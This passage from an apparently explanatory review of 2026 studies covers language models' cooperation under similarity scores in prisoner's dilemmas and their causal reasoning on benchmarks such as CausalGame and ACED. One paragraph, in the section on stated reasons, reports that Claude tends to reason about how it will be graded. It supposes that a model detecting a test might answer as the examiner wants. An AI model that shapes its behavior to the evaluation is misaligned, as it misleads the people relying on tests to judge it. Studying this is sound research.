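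| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reached 70% cooperation at a similarity of 80%, then fell back to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defected |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both actions throughout, cooperating slightly more as similarity rose |

The six models in the first three rows began to cooperate fully at similarities between 60% and 80%. With only ten samples, Claude's 70% could easily be off by 15 points, but an error that size would not explain its fall to zero. The researchers chose the newer models partly for their low cost, so stronger models may behave differently.

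#### How the models used the number

Many responses included a calculation of expected value, but the calculations differed. In one, Claude took the similarity s to be the probability that its partner would make the same choice. Cooperating is then worth 2s and defecting is worth s + 3 × (1 − s) = 3 − 2s, so cooperating is better when s is above 3/4. At a similarity of 80%, Claude calculated values of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, and cooperated.

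More often, the models assumed that the partner would copy their choice with probability s and otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2s and defecting 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 1/2. At a similarity of 40%, Qwen used this calculation to value cooperating at 0.8 and defecting at 1, and it defected.

The switches at 60–80% leave open which calculation the models generally follow, but another experiment helps distinguish the two. The researchers increased what each player gains when the other cooperates, by 3 points in one version and 8 in another. If a partner who doesn't copy the model always defects, the threshold for cooperating falls from 1/2 to 1/5 with the smaller increase and 1/10 with the larger. If that partner instead does the opposite of what the model does, the threshold falls only from 3/4 to 3/5 and 11/20. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost every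 time once similarity reached 10–30%, which fits the first assumption much better.

Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no clear difference, as we would expect if the models were comparing expected values. Gemini's switch became sharper and moved closer to 50% when it had more time to reason. When the researchers ranked the outcomes instead of assigning points, the models usually filled in the standard points themselves.

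Payoff size matters more in some other settings. *More at Stake* (2026) tested five models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that cooperation depended on the scale of the payoffs and the language of the prompt. When no payoff exceeded 1, all five cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. Neither EDT nor CDT can explain an effect of scale, since multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the best action unchanged under both.

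### Similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues developed a theory of how players might use a similarity score. It starts from a strategy that both players are expected to follow. A player who considers switching to another strategy assumes that her partner will make the same switch with probability b, which is their similarity, and will otherwise keep to the expected strategy. If neither player would gain from any such switch, the expected strategy is a similarity equilibrium. With s for the expected strategy, s′ for the alternative, and the player's own strategy listed first, this requires:

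u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, b × s′ + (1 − b) × s)

The twin prisoner's dilemma in the previous section had payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With those payoffs:

- If both players are expected to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 and switching to defection is worth b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5 = 5 − 4b.
- If both are expected to defect, defecting is worth 1 and switching to cooperation is worth b × 3 + (1 − b) × 0 = 3b.

Mutual cooperation is therefore stable against a complete switch when b is at least 1/2, and mutual defection when b is at most 1/3.

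The full definition also allows a player to switch to a random mixture, which makes both limits stricter. Suppose both players are expected to cooperate, and one considers defecting 1% of the time. If her partner makes the same switch, the two still randomise separately, so they will almost never defect together. She gains 2 points whenever she defects and loses 3 whenever her partner does. Her partner defects b times as often as she does, so the switch benefits her if 3b is less than 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore fully stable only when b is at least 2/3. By similar reasoning, mutual defection is stable only when b is at most 1/4. When b is between 1/4 and 2/3, both players cooperate with probability (4b − 1)/(b + 1) in equilibrium. For example, they cooperate with probability 2/3 when b is 1/2.

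With the experiments' payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both limits are 1/2, even if players can randomise. Mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium when similarity is above 1/2, and mutual defection is the only one when it is below.

#### How it differs from plain EDT

A player has to reason evidentially to cooperate in a similarity equilibrium, because CDT recommends defecting however similar the players are. But EDT doesn't specify how likely the partner is to cooperate given each choice. In a similarity equilibrium, those probabilities depend on what the players already expect.

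Suppose the similarity is 0.7 and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. If similarity is simply the probability that the two choices match, cooperating is worth 2.1 and defecting 2.2, so EDT recommends defecting. The similarity is just below the 5/7 needed for EDT to recommend cooperating. If both players already expect cooperation, a player who cooperates is certain that her partner will too, so cooperating is worth 3. Defecting is still worth 2.2, so she cooperates.

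When b is 0, a similarity equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, the players must choose the best strategy they could both follow, as EDT recommends to exact copies. Some games have no equilibrium for values of b in between. Kundu and colleagues present the theory as a description of how models choose and don't claim to settle how an ideal agent should choose.

#### Other games

The theory describes the models less well in a game with three players. Each can keep one unit or contribute it to a common pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. Every unit contributed gives each player 0.5. A player who contributes gets back 0.5 from her own unit and can expect another 2 × b × 0.5 = b because the other two may do the same. Contributing is better than keeping the unit when 0.5 + b is above 1, so the threshold for b is again 1/2.

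At similarities of 60% or more, only Gemini contributed at high rates. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude never contributed. Kundu and colleagues point out that at a similarity of 50%, both partners would follow only 25% of the time. That may make the models less likely to contribute, but it shouldn't affect their calculation, because each partner's contribution is worth 0.5 whether or not the other contributes.

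Similarity also matters in games without a dominant action. In the stag hunt, each player gets 5 if both hunt a stag, 0 for hunting it alone, and 3 for hunting a hare. The models usually hunted the stag even without a similarity score, so the main effect came from low scores, which made them less likely to rely on their partner.

In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and both suffer badly if neither gives way. At a similarity of 0%, Gemma never gave way. The reasoning behind such choices was that a completely different partner would give way. On that reading, 0% means that the partner will do the opposite, not that the two decisions are unrelated.

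### Scores that are only noise

A similarity score is a reason to cooperate only if it is evidence about the partner's choice. To test whether the models took this into account, Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from one of ten sources. Some were at least plausibly relevant, such as the Newcomb-like questions, moral dilemmas or the model's own play in similarity games. Others were personality tests or a career questionnaire about activities such as driving a bus. In two controls, an outside process tossed a coin or rolled a die for each model, so a match was no evidence of how the models decide.

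The source of the scores made little difference. Gemini and Claude responded to the random scores much as they did to the others. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the random scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when a random score was 100%. A perfect match over many coin tosses might make a player doubt that the tosses were random, but it would still be poor evidence about how the partner would play.

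Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. They might have inferred from this message that their partner was another AI model, but it contained no information about how similar the partner was to them.

Wording also affected some models' choices. In another test, the researchers replaced a phrase such as "70% similar" with the equivalent "30% different". Gemini and GPT 5.4 mini behaved much as before, and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less. Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%, and Claude always defected. An agent that used the score only to calculate probabilities wouldn't respond to this change.

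#### Measured similarity

The researchers also calculated real scores by comparing five models' answers to 150 questions from each of four tests, then had the models play each other with those scores. An average of 1 point would mean that everyone defected, and 2 that everyone cooperated. The models averaged 1.73 points with scores from moral dilemmas and 1.71 with scores from a personality test. With scores from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, they averaged only 1.02, because their answers often differed.

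The researchers then had each model read another's answers and reasoning on the same exam and judge how similar the two models were. The models judged each other to be much more alike than their answers showed, and the average rose to 1.62. But the judgement changed only the score, not how the partner made decisions. One of the five models, GPT 5.4 mini, defected whatever the score in the first experiment. If it does the same here, a partner that trusts a high score gets nothing. Tewolde, one of the researchers, accordingly describes this kind of cooperation in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* as potentially "poorly grounded".

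### Whether the stated reasons explain the choice

Before choosing, the players wrote out their reasoning, which another language model classified using 17 categories. Maximising one's own points was an important consideration for every model. As similarity rose, up to 96% of responses also included superrationality, the idea that players in the same position will probably reach the same decision. Concern for the players' combined total was rare. Kundu and colleagues conclude that the models cooperated largely because they thought it would earn them more points.

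When the payoffs changed, the models cooperated at lower similarities if the calculation favored it, which supports this conclusion. Their responses to random scores and to the word "different" count against it. Written reasoning also doesn't always determine the choice. At a similarity of exactly 50%, two Kimi responses correctly found that cooperating and defecting were worth the same. One cooperated because this made mutual cooperation possible, and the other defected because that seemed safer.

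The models' reasoning also doesn't always distinguish evidence from influence. In one response, Gemma cooperated "to increase the probability that the other player also chooses" cooperation. Taken literally, this means its choice would influence the other player's, which is false because the players choose simultaneously. Gemma may have meant only that its choice was evidence of the other player's. Either belief would lead it to cooperate, so its choice doesn't reveal which one it held.

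GPT 5.4 mini accepted that its partner would reason the same way but still defected. In one response at 100% similarity, it showed that defecting was better whatever the partner did, then predicted that the partner would conclude the same. It never compared mutual cooperation with mutual defection as the two possible results of identical reasoning. Claude made the same argument in a response at 100% similarity, which may explain why it stopped cooperating at the highest similarities.

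Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning reflects its later behavior well, but also that the model tends to reason about how its answers will be graded. A model that detects a test of cooperation might choose what it predicts the examiner wants. A stronger test of the stated reasons would be to edit them, for example by changing the calculated value of cooperating, and see whether the choice changes.

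### Correlation, identity and past behavior

Two other studies from 2026 gave models different kinds of information about their partners. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, by Za, Panos and Čuhel, reports an analysis of more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. The researchers told a model whether its partner would reach the same conclusion, instead of giving it a graded score, and varied whether the partner was the same model or a stranger.

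When a partner's choices were correlated with their own, the models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves. An agent that follows EDT should behave this way, because a partner's identity matters to it only as evidence of what the partner will do. The result also suggests that models that cooperate with their copies aren't simply favoring their own kind. But the models had been told about the correlation, so the result doesn't show whether they could recognize one themselves.

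Za and colleagues also found that the same instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on different model families. This is unsurprising if the models apply different standards of rationality, since philosophers also disagree about what rationality requires. After observing a model in 5–10 scenarios, the researchers could still predict about half of the variation in its choices in new ones.

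In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) left the models to infer similarity from behavior. Their agents saw either a complete record of their earlier games with each other or records of how each had played against the same set of other characters. Agents that planned their choices settled consistently into stable cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues explain this with their earlier theory of embedded agents, in which an agent treats its own decision as evidence of what a similar partner will decide.

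Kundu and colleagues point out that a full record reveals more than similarity. An agent can use it to build a detailed picture of its partner, which it can't do with a single score. If the record is of games between the two players, a model that has learned to return favors might also cooperate because its partner cooperated before. Such reciprocity is a less likely explanation when each agent has seen its partner play only against others, because neither has a favor to return. Records of games against others are also better evidence than a matching series of coin tosses, because they show how the partner makes decisions.

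## How well language-model agents tell causes from correlations

An agent that chooses actions for their effects has to find out what those effects are. This takes several abilities, and a language model can have one without the others. For example, it may be able to state that a common cause can make two things correlate, but be unable to choose an experiment that would reveal such a cause. Or it may run the right experiment and then fail to choose the best action given the results.

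### Why capable agents need causal knowledge

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that does well across enough changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. They measure performance by regret, the gap between the agent's expected utility and the best achievable. The changes are interventions, such as fixing a variable's value or shifting it by a set amount, and random mixtures of these. The agent knows what has changed but can't practise under the new conditions.

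Their proof recovers the causal model from the points at which the agent's decision switches. Susan's population can illustrate the idea. Suppose a program guesses whether a random person will get cancer, and scores 1 for a correct guess. We tell it that an accident will give everyone cancer with probability q, and that otherwise a new law will make everyone smoke. Since P(cancer | do(smoke)) is 0.14, the program should guess cancer when

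q + (1 − q) × 0.14 > 0.5

This holds when q is above about 0.42. If the law bans smoking instead, the switching point is the same, because smoking is harmless in this population. A program that treated the recorded cancer rates as effects of smoking would switch at about 0.31 under compulsory smoking and 0.46 under a ban. A program's guesses therefore reveal the effect it attributes to smoking, and if they are always the best possible guesses, that effect must be correct.

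Under the general theorem, if an agent has zero regret after every such change, one can recover from its policy the causal graph and the probabilities for everything that influences its utility. If its regret is small but not zero, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a particular treatment. To keep making good decisions without experimenting on them, she needs to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms.

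The theorem has exceptions, such as finely tuned environments in which a variable changes how much an outcome varies but not its average. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the environment, which excludes most of the actions agents might take. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes that restriction, so its version covers a robot that moves and transforms things in a factory. The most demanding assumption is that the agent copes with changes to all the relevant variables, including ones it can't observe.

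#### Agents that can pursue many goals

A second theorem varies the agent's goals and keeps the environment fixed. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that can achieve long sequences of subgoals. Suppose a robot's gripper works 70% of the time, and we ask the robot to commit to either at most k successes in 100 attempts or more than k. A competent robot will choose "more than k" when k is well below 70 and "at most k" when k is well above 70, so the value of k at which it switches reveals the gripper's success rate.

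Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, and P̂ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. If the agent achieves every goal of up to n steps at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent, then:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 7.5 percentage points of the true value for goals of up to 101 steps, and within about 2.4 points for goals of up to 1,001 steps. An agent that only has to achieve immediate results does not need such a model.

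This version of the theorem covers deterministic agents that observe the full state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that randomise and to environments that agents can only partly observe. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement that agents succeed at every goal with the requirement that they perform well on average.

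The recovered probabilities, P(next state | state, action), are associational. Nayebi points out that they are also interventional only if choosing an action amounts to intervening on it, and adds an error term for any difference between the two. They also do not determine what would have happened in the same episode if the agent had acted differently. Richens and colleagues note that the probabilities may not show which of two variables in the same state causes the other. Adapting to a new environment therefore requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

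#### From the theorems to actual models

These theorems don't show that any particular language model has learned causes, because they don't show that the model meets their conditions. A model can do well on familiar problems and fail after a change that its training didn't cover. Nayebi stresses that an agent need not make distinctions that its goals never test. Even if a policy encodes a causal model, the agent may be unable to state it or plan with it.

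Needing causal knowledge also doesn't guarantee that an agent will acquire it. Richens and Everitt warn that an agent can't learn the causal model if the training data don't identify it, however strongly training rewards learning it. Susan's records are an example when they leave out the gene.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

A model can still learn from records how to find causes for itself. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, using five variables, A to E, whose influences on one another changed from episode to episode. An expert program set each variable in turn, observed the others, and then made the change that would most increase a named target variable. The researchers trained a neural network only to predict the expert's actions.

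In the training records, D never influenced E, even indirectly, but in the tests E depended mainly on D. The network found this new link by running its own experiments and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. Its final choices matched the expert's better than simpler rules did, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest target value, or following correlations. In another test with ten variables, it experimented on only the five marked as relevant, even when that set had never appeared in training.

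This is possible because the records contained experiments. A model trained on a scientific paper gets the results of interventions without performing any, as a human reader does. The expert also began each episode without knowing the causes, so its later choices depended on results that the network could see, unlike the choices of the expert who knew which box held the prize.

The researchers also tested Chinchilla, an early language model with 70 billion parameters. In a text game, one feature of an object (color, shape or texture) determined the reward, and Chinchilla could alter objects to find out which. After seeing four worked examples in which the reward always depended on one of the same two features, it could solve games in which the third mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues caution that their causal systems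 were small and that learning from one's own actions can be much more effective.

### Learning from the drones that come back

Tests published in 2026 give language models harder systems to investigate. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 30 models each design a drone by choosing how well to protect seven components. Before submitting a design, a model could test 200 drones in up to ten batches, but it could inspect only the ones that survived. The game then tried the submitted design on 1,000 drones.

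In one family of scenarios, a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy detect the drone. Suppose that storms break half of all antennas, and that 80% of drones with a broken antenna survive, compared with 40% of the others. Out of 100 drones, 60 will return, and 40 of those will have broken antennas. A designer who sees this may strengthen the antennas. If every antenna then worked, survival would fall from 60% to 40%. In the other family, hidden electromagnetic interference affects both how high drones fly and whether they fail, so altitude appears to matter more than it does.

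The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 68.0% survival, while the best possible designs achieve 78–85%, depending on the scenario. Submitting the starting design unchanged gave 49.0%. Removing the survivorship bias raised average survival from 63.8% to 72.5%, so misleading data explain a good part of the shortfall. More reasoning didn't help consistently. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% at its normal setting, 67.8% at high effort and 65.4% at the highest.

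Models failed partly because they chose experiments poorly. In 74% of 504 sessions on the antenna scenarios, the model tried no more than two settings for at least one component. Some models also failed to act on what they had found. In about 10% of these sessions, the model tried a suitably weak antenna but submitted a much stronger one. In one session, Claude reached 70% survival with an antenna setting of 5, then submitted a setting of 10.

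The models were worst at explaining the hidden causes. Other language models graded their reports, and only 5–7% of sessions earned credit for causal reasoning. Among sessions whose test designs had survival rates of 75–85%, those with sound causal reasoning did 3 points better in the final trial than in their tests, and the rest did 4.5 points worse. Models that understood the causes may have been less likely to choose a design because of a lucky batch, although this evidence is only correlational.

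The models were evidently much better at using a hint about the hidden cause than at discovering that cause. The game's interface at first accidentally revealed the scenario's name, such as one containing the words "deployment zone trap". On trials where models picked up on the name, it raised survival by an average of 18.5 points. The researchers removed the leak before collecting their main results.

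### Finding out why a system has failed

Newer models are better at choosing experiments but still often stop before reaching a solution. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models simulated systems whose output had dropped, such as a greenhouse or a data center. Each system had about 25 controls. Some acted on the cause, while others only relieved the symptoms, did harm or did nothing. These roles were random, so knowing about real greenhouses was little help. A model could run 15 experiments and then had to recommend a fix and explain the fault.

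A model solved a case if its causal explanation was largely correct and its fix achieved at least 90% of the improvement from the best fix the researchers' search had found. GPT-6 Astra solved 43% of the 54 cases, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%, averaged over three runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with publicly available weights solved less than 4%.

Because the simulator could grade every experiment as if it were a recommendation, the researchers could see where each investigation stopped. These are the percentages of cases in each model's first run:

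| Model | Tested a relevant control by itself | Tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Opus often failed to test a relevant control in the helpful direction, and correlations in the records could disguise which direction that was. The GPT-6 models usually tested the helpful direction but then missed the right dose or a second control. Agents had much less trouble acting on a good result. Across all the models, an agent that had run a working fix recommended it 95% of the time. Only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation, so a model can select the right action without being able to explain why it works.

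No model repaired more than 6% of the systems in which two independent faults each caused part of the loss. The models did equally badly when a treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another. Limited memory also hurt performance, because on each turn a model received only its latest result and its own notes. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra solved 56% of cases, up from 41% in its first run. But individual scores are uncertain, because GPT-6.1 Sol scored 43%, 22% and 31% in three runs on the same cases.

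A simple program repaired 51% of the systems, almost as many as the best model, GPT-6 Astra, which repaired 53%. The program ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and tested them in that order, but it was poor at explaining the faults. Correlations can thus help in choosing what to test, even if they are a poor guide to what to do.

In a second set of tasks, the researchers told models which causal question to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered up to 90% of the harder questions correctly, and GPT-6 Astra up to 77%. GPT-6 Astra had done better than Gemini on the repair tasks, which suggests that answering a causal question and deciding what to investigate are different skills. But models had only four turns for each question, so the scores also reflect how efficiently they worked.

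### Taking the final judgement away from the model

If a model answers narrow causal questions better than broad ones, a developer could have it answer only narrow ones. Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, tried this on Corr2Cause, a test of formal causal rules. Each problem lists which variables are correlated and which are independent, and the model has to judge whether a causal claim must be true.

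In this method, a language model first proposes several causal graphs that might fit the list. A separate program then picks the most informative question of the form "would this variable change if we intervened on that one?" The model answers yes or no, and the program updates the probability of each graph. Suppose two graphs start out equally likely and the model's answers are wrong 10% of the time. One answer that fits only the first graph raises that graph's probability to 0.9, and a second, independent answer that also fits only the first graph raises it to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99.

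GLM-5.1's F1 score, which penalizes both missed claims and false alarms, was 34.2 out of 100 when the model was asked for the verdict directly and 93.2 with this method. The much smaller LLaMA-7B rose from 26.8 to 72.6. The models were therefore far better at supplying the parts of the argument than at drawing the conclusion.

No one performs the interventions in this method, so it provides no new evidence about the world. If the listed facts fit both a graph in which A causes B and one in which B causes A, the model's answer about what an intervention would do is only a guess. Asking the model more questions would only raise the confidence the program assigns to that guess.

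Roy and Parbhoo also argue that ordinary training can't solve this kind of problem, because the descriptions of two different graphs may be nearly identical. Their proof assumes that training barely changes how the model represents its inputs, so it doesn't establish a limit on language models in general. A version of LLaMA-7B trained on the original test scored 92.0, though only on graphs with up to six variables.

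Their other claims are weaker. They state that, with n candidate graphs and an error rate of η, the program finds the right graph within T questions with a probability of at least 1 − nη^T, where T is log n / log((1 − η)/η), rounded up. For eight graphs and a 1% error rate, the formula gives at least a 92% chance of success after one question. But one yes-or-no answer can't distinguish eight graphs, so the guarantee can't be right as stated. They also report better results than trained models on a new test with up to 24 variables. Every causal claim in that test is false, so a program that always answered "no" would get a perfect score.

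### When the correlation and the effect have opposite signs

Another possible remedy is to train models on more interventions. In *Evidence-Type Competition* (July 2026), Xun tested this with a small language model (25.7 million parameters) trained entirely on artificial worlds. In the test worlds, a hidden common cause made the correlation between two variables negative although the true effect was positive, much as Coco's pill looked harmful although it helped. The model saw a few records from a world and had to predict one variable after an intervention on another.

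Xun varied the share of training examples that came from interventions while keeping the records in the prompt observational:

| Interventional share of training | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of worlds with the right sign | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Accuracy did not improve steadily, and Xun attributes the initial accuracy of 0.5 to chance. The model's predicted effect grew in size from 0.169 to 0.384 but stayed negative. Xun's explanation is that the model learned from interventions how strongly to respond, but copied the direction from the observed correlation. Copying usually worked in training because most pairs of variables had no hidden common cause.

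With only observational records in the prompt, the true effect may not be identifiable, so the model can't be blamed for every error. A fairer test is whether it uses interventional records when it has them. Xun trained further models with different records in the prompt and tested them on the same 50 worlds:

| Records in the prompt | Right sign | No clear effect | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
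| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Both kinds | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventional only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The model trained on both observational and interventional records had the evidence it needed but still often followed the correlation. Doubling the number of interventional records in its prompt didn't help, but after the observational records were deleted, the model got the sign right in seven of the nine worlds tested, without any retraining. Xun concludes that the model had learned to use interventional evidence, and that the observational records in the prompt suppressed this ability. The suppression grew with the number of observational records. In 37 worlds, the model was right 31 times with one observational record in the prompt, 22 times with two and 17 times with four.

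The score of 41 out of 50 overstates what the interventional-only model had learned, because every effect in these worlds was positive. On causal problems adapted from another benchmark, it predicted a positive effect almost every time, including 24 of the 27 cases where the true effect was negative. Xun therefore retrained the models on worlds with effects of both signs. On new worlds of this kind, the interventional-only model recovered about three-quarters of the true effect on average, in the right direction. The model that also saw observational records recovered almost nothing. On the outside benchmark, the retrained interventional-only model still tended to give positive answers.

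The conflict also appeared in a model with 0.93 billion parameters. The model got the sign wrong in 14 of 44 worlds with both kinds of record and in 3 of 50 with interventional records alone. Xun didn't test large commercial models. An agent built on one will often have both kinds of evidence in its context, such as old logs and the results of its own tests. If the agent still takes the direction of the effect from the logs, more test results may not be enough.
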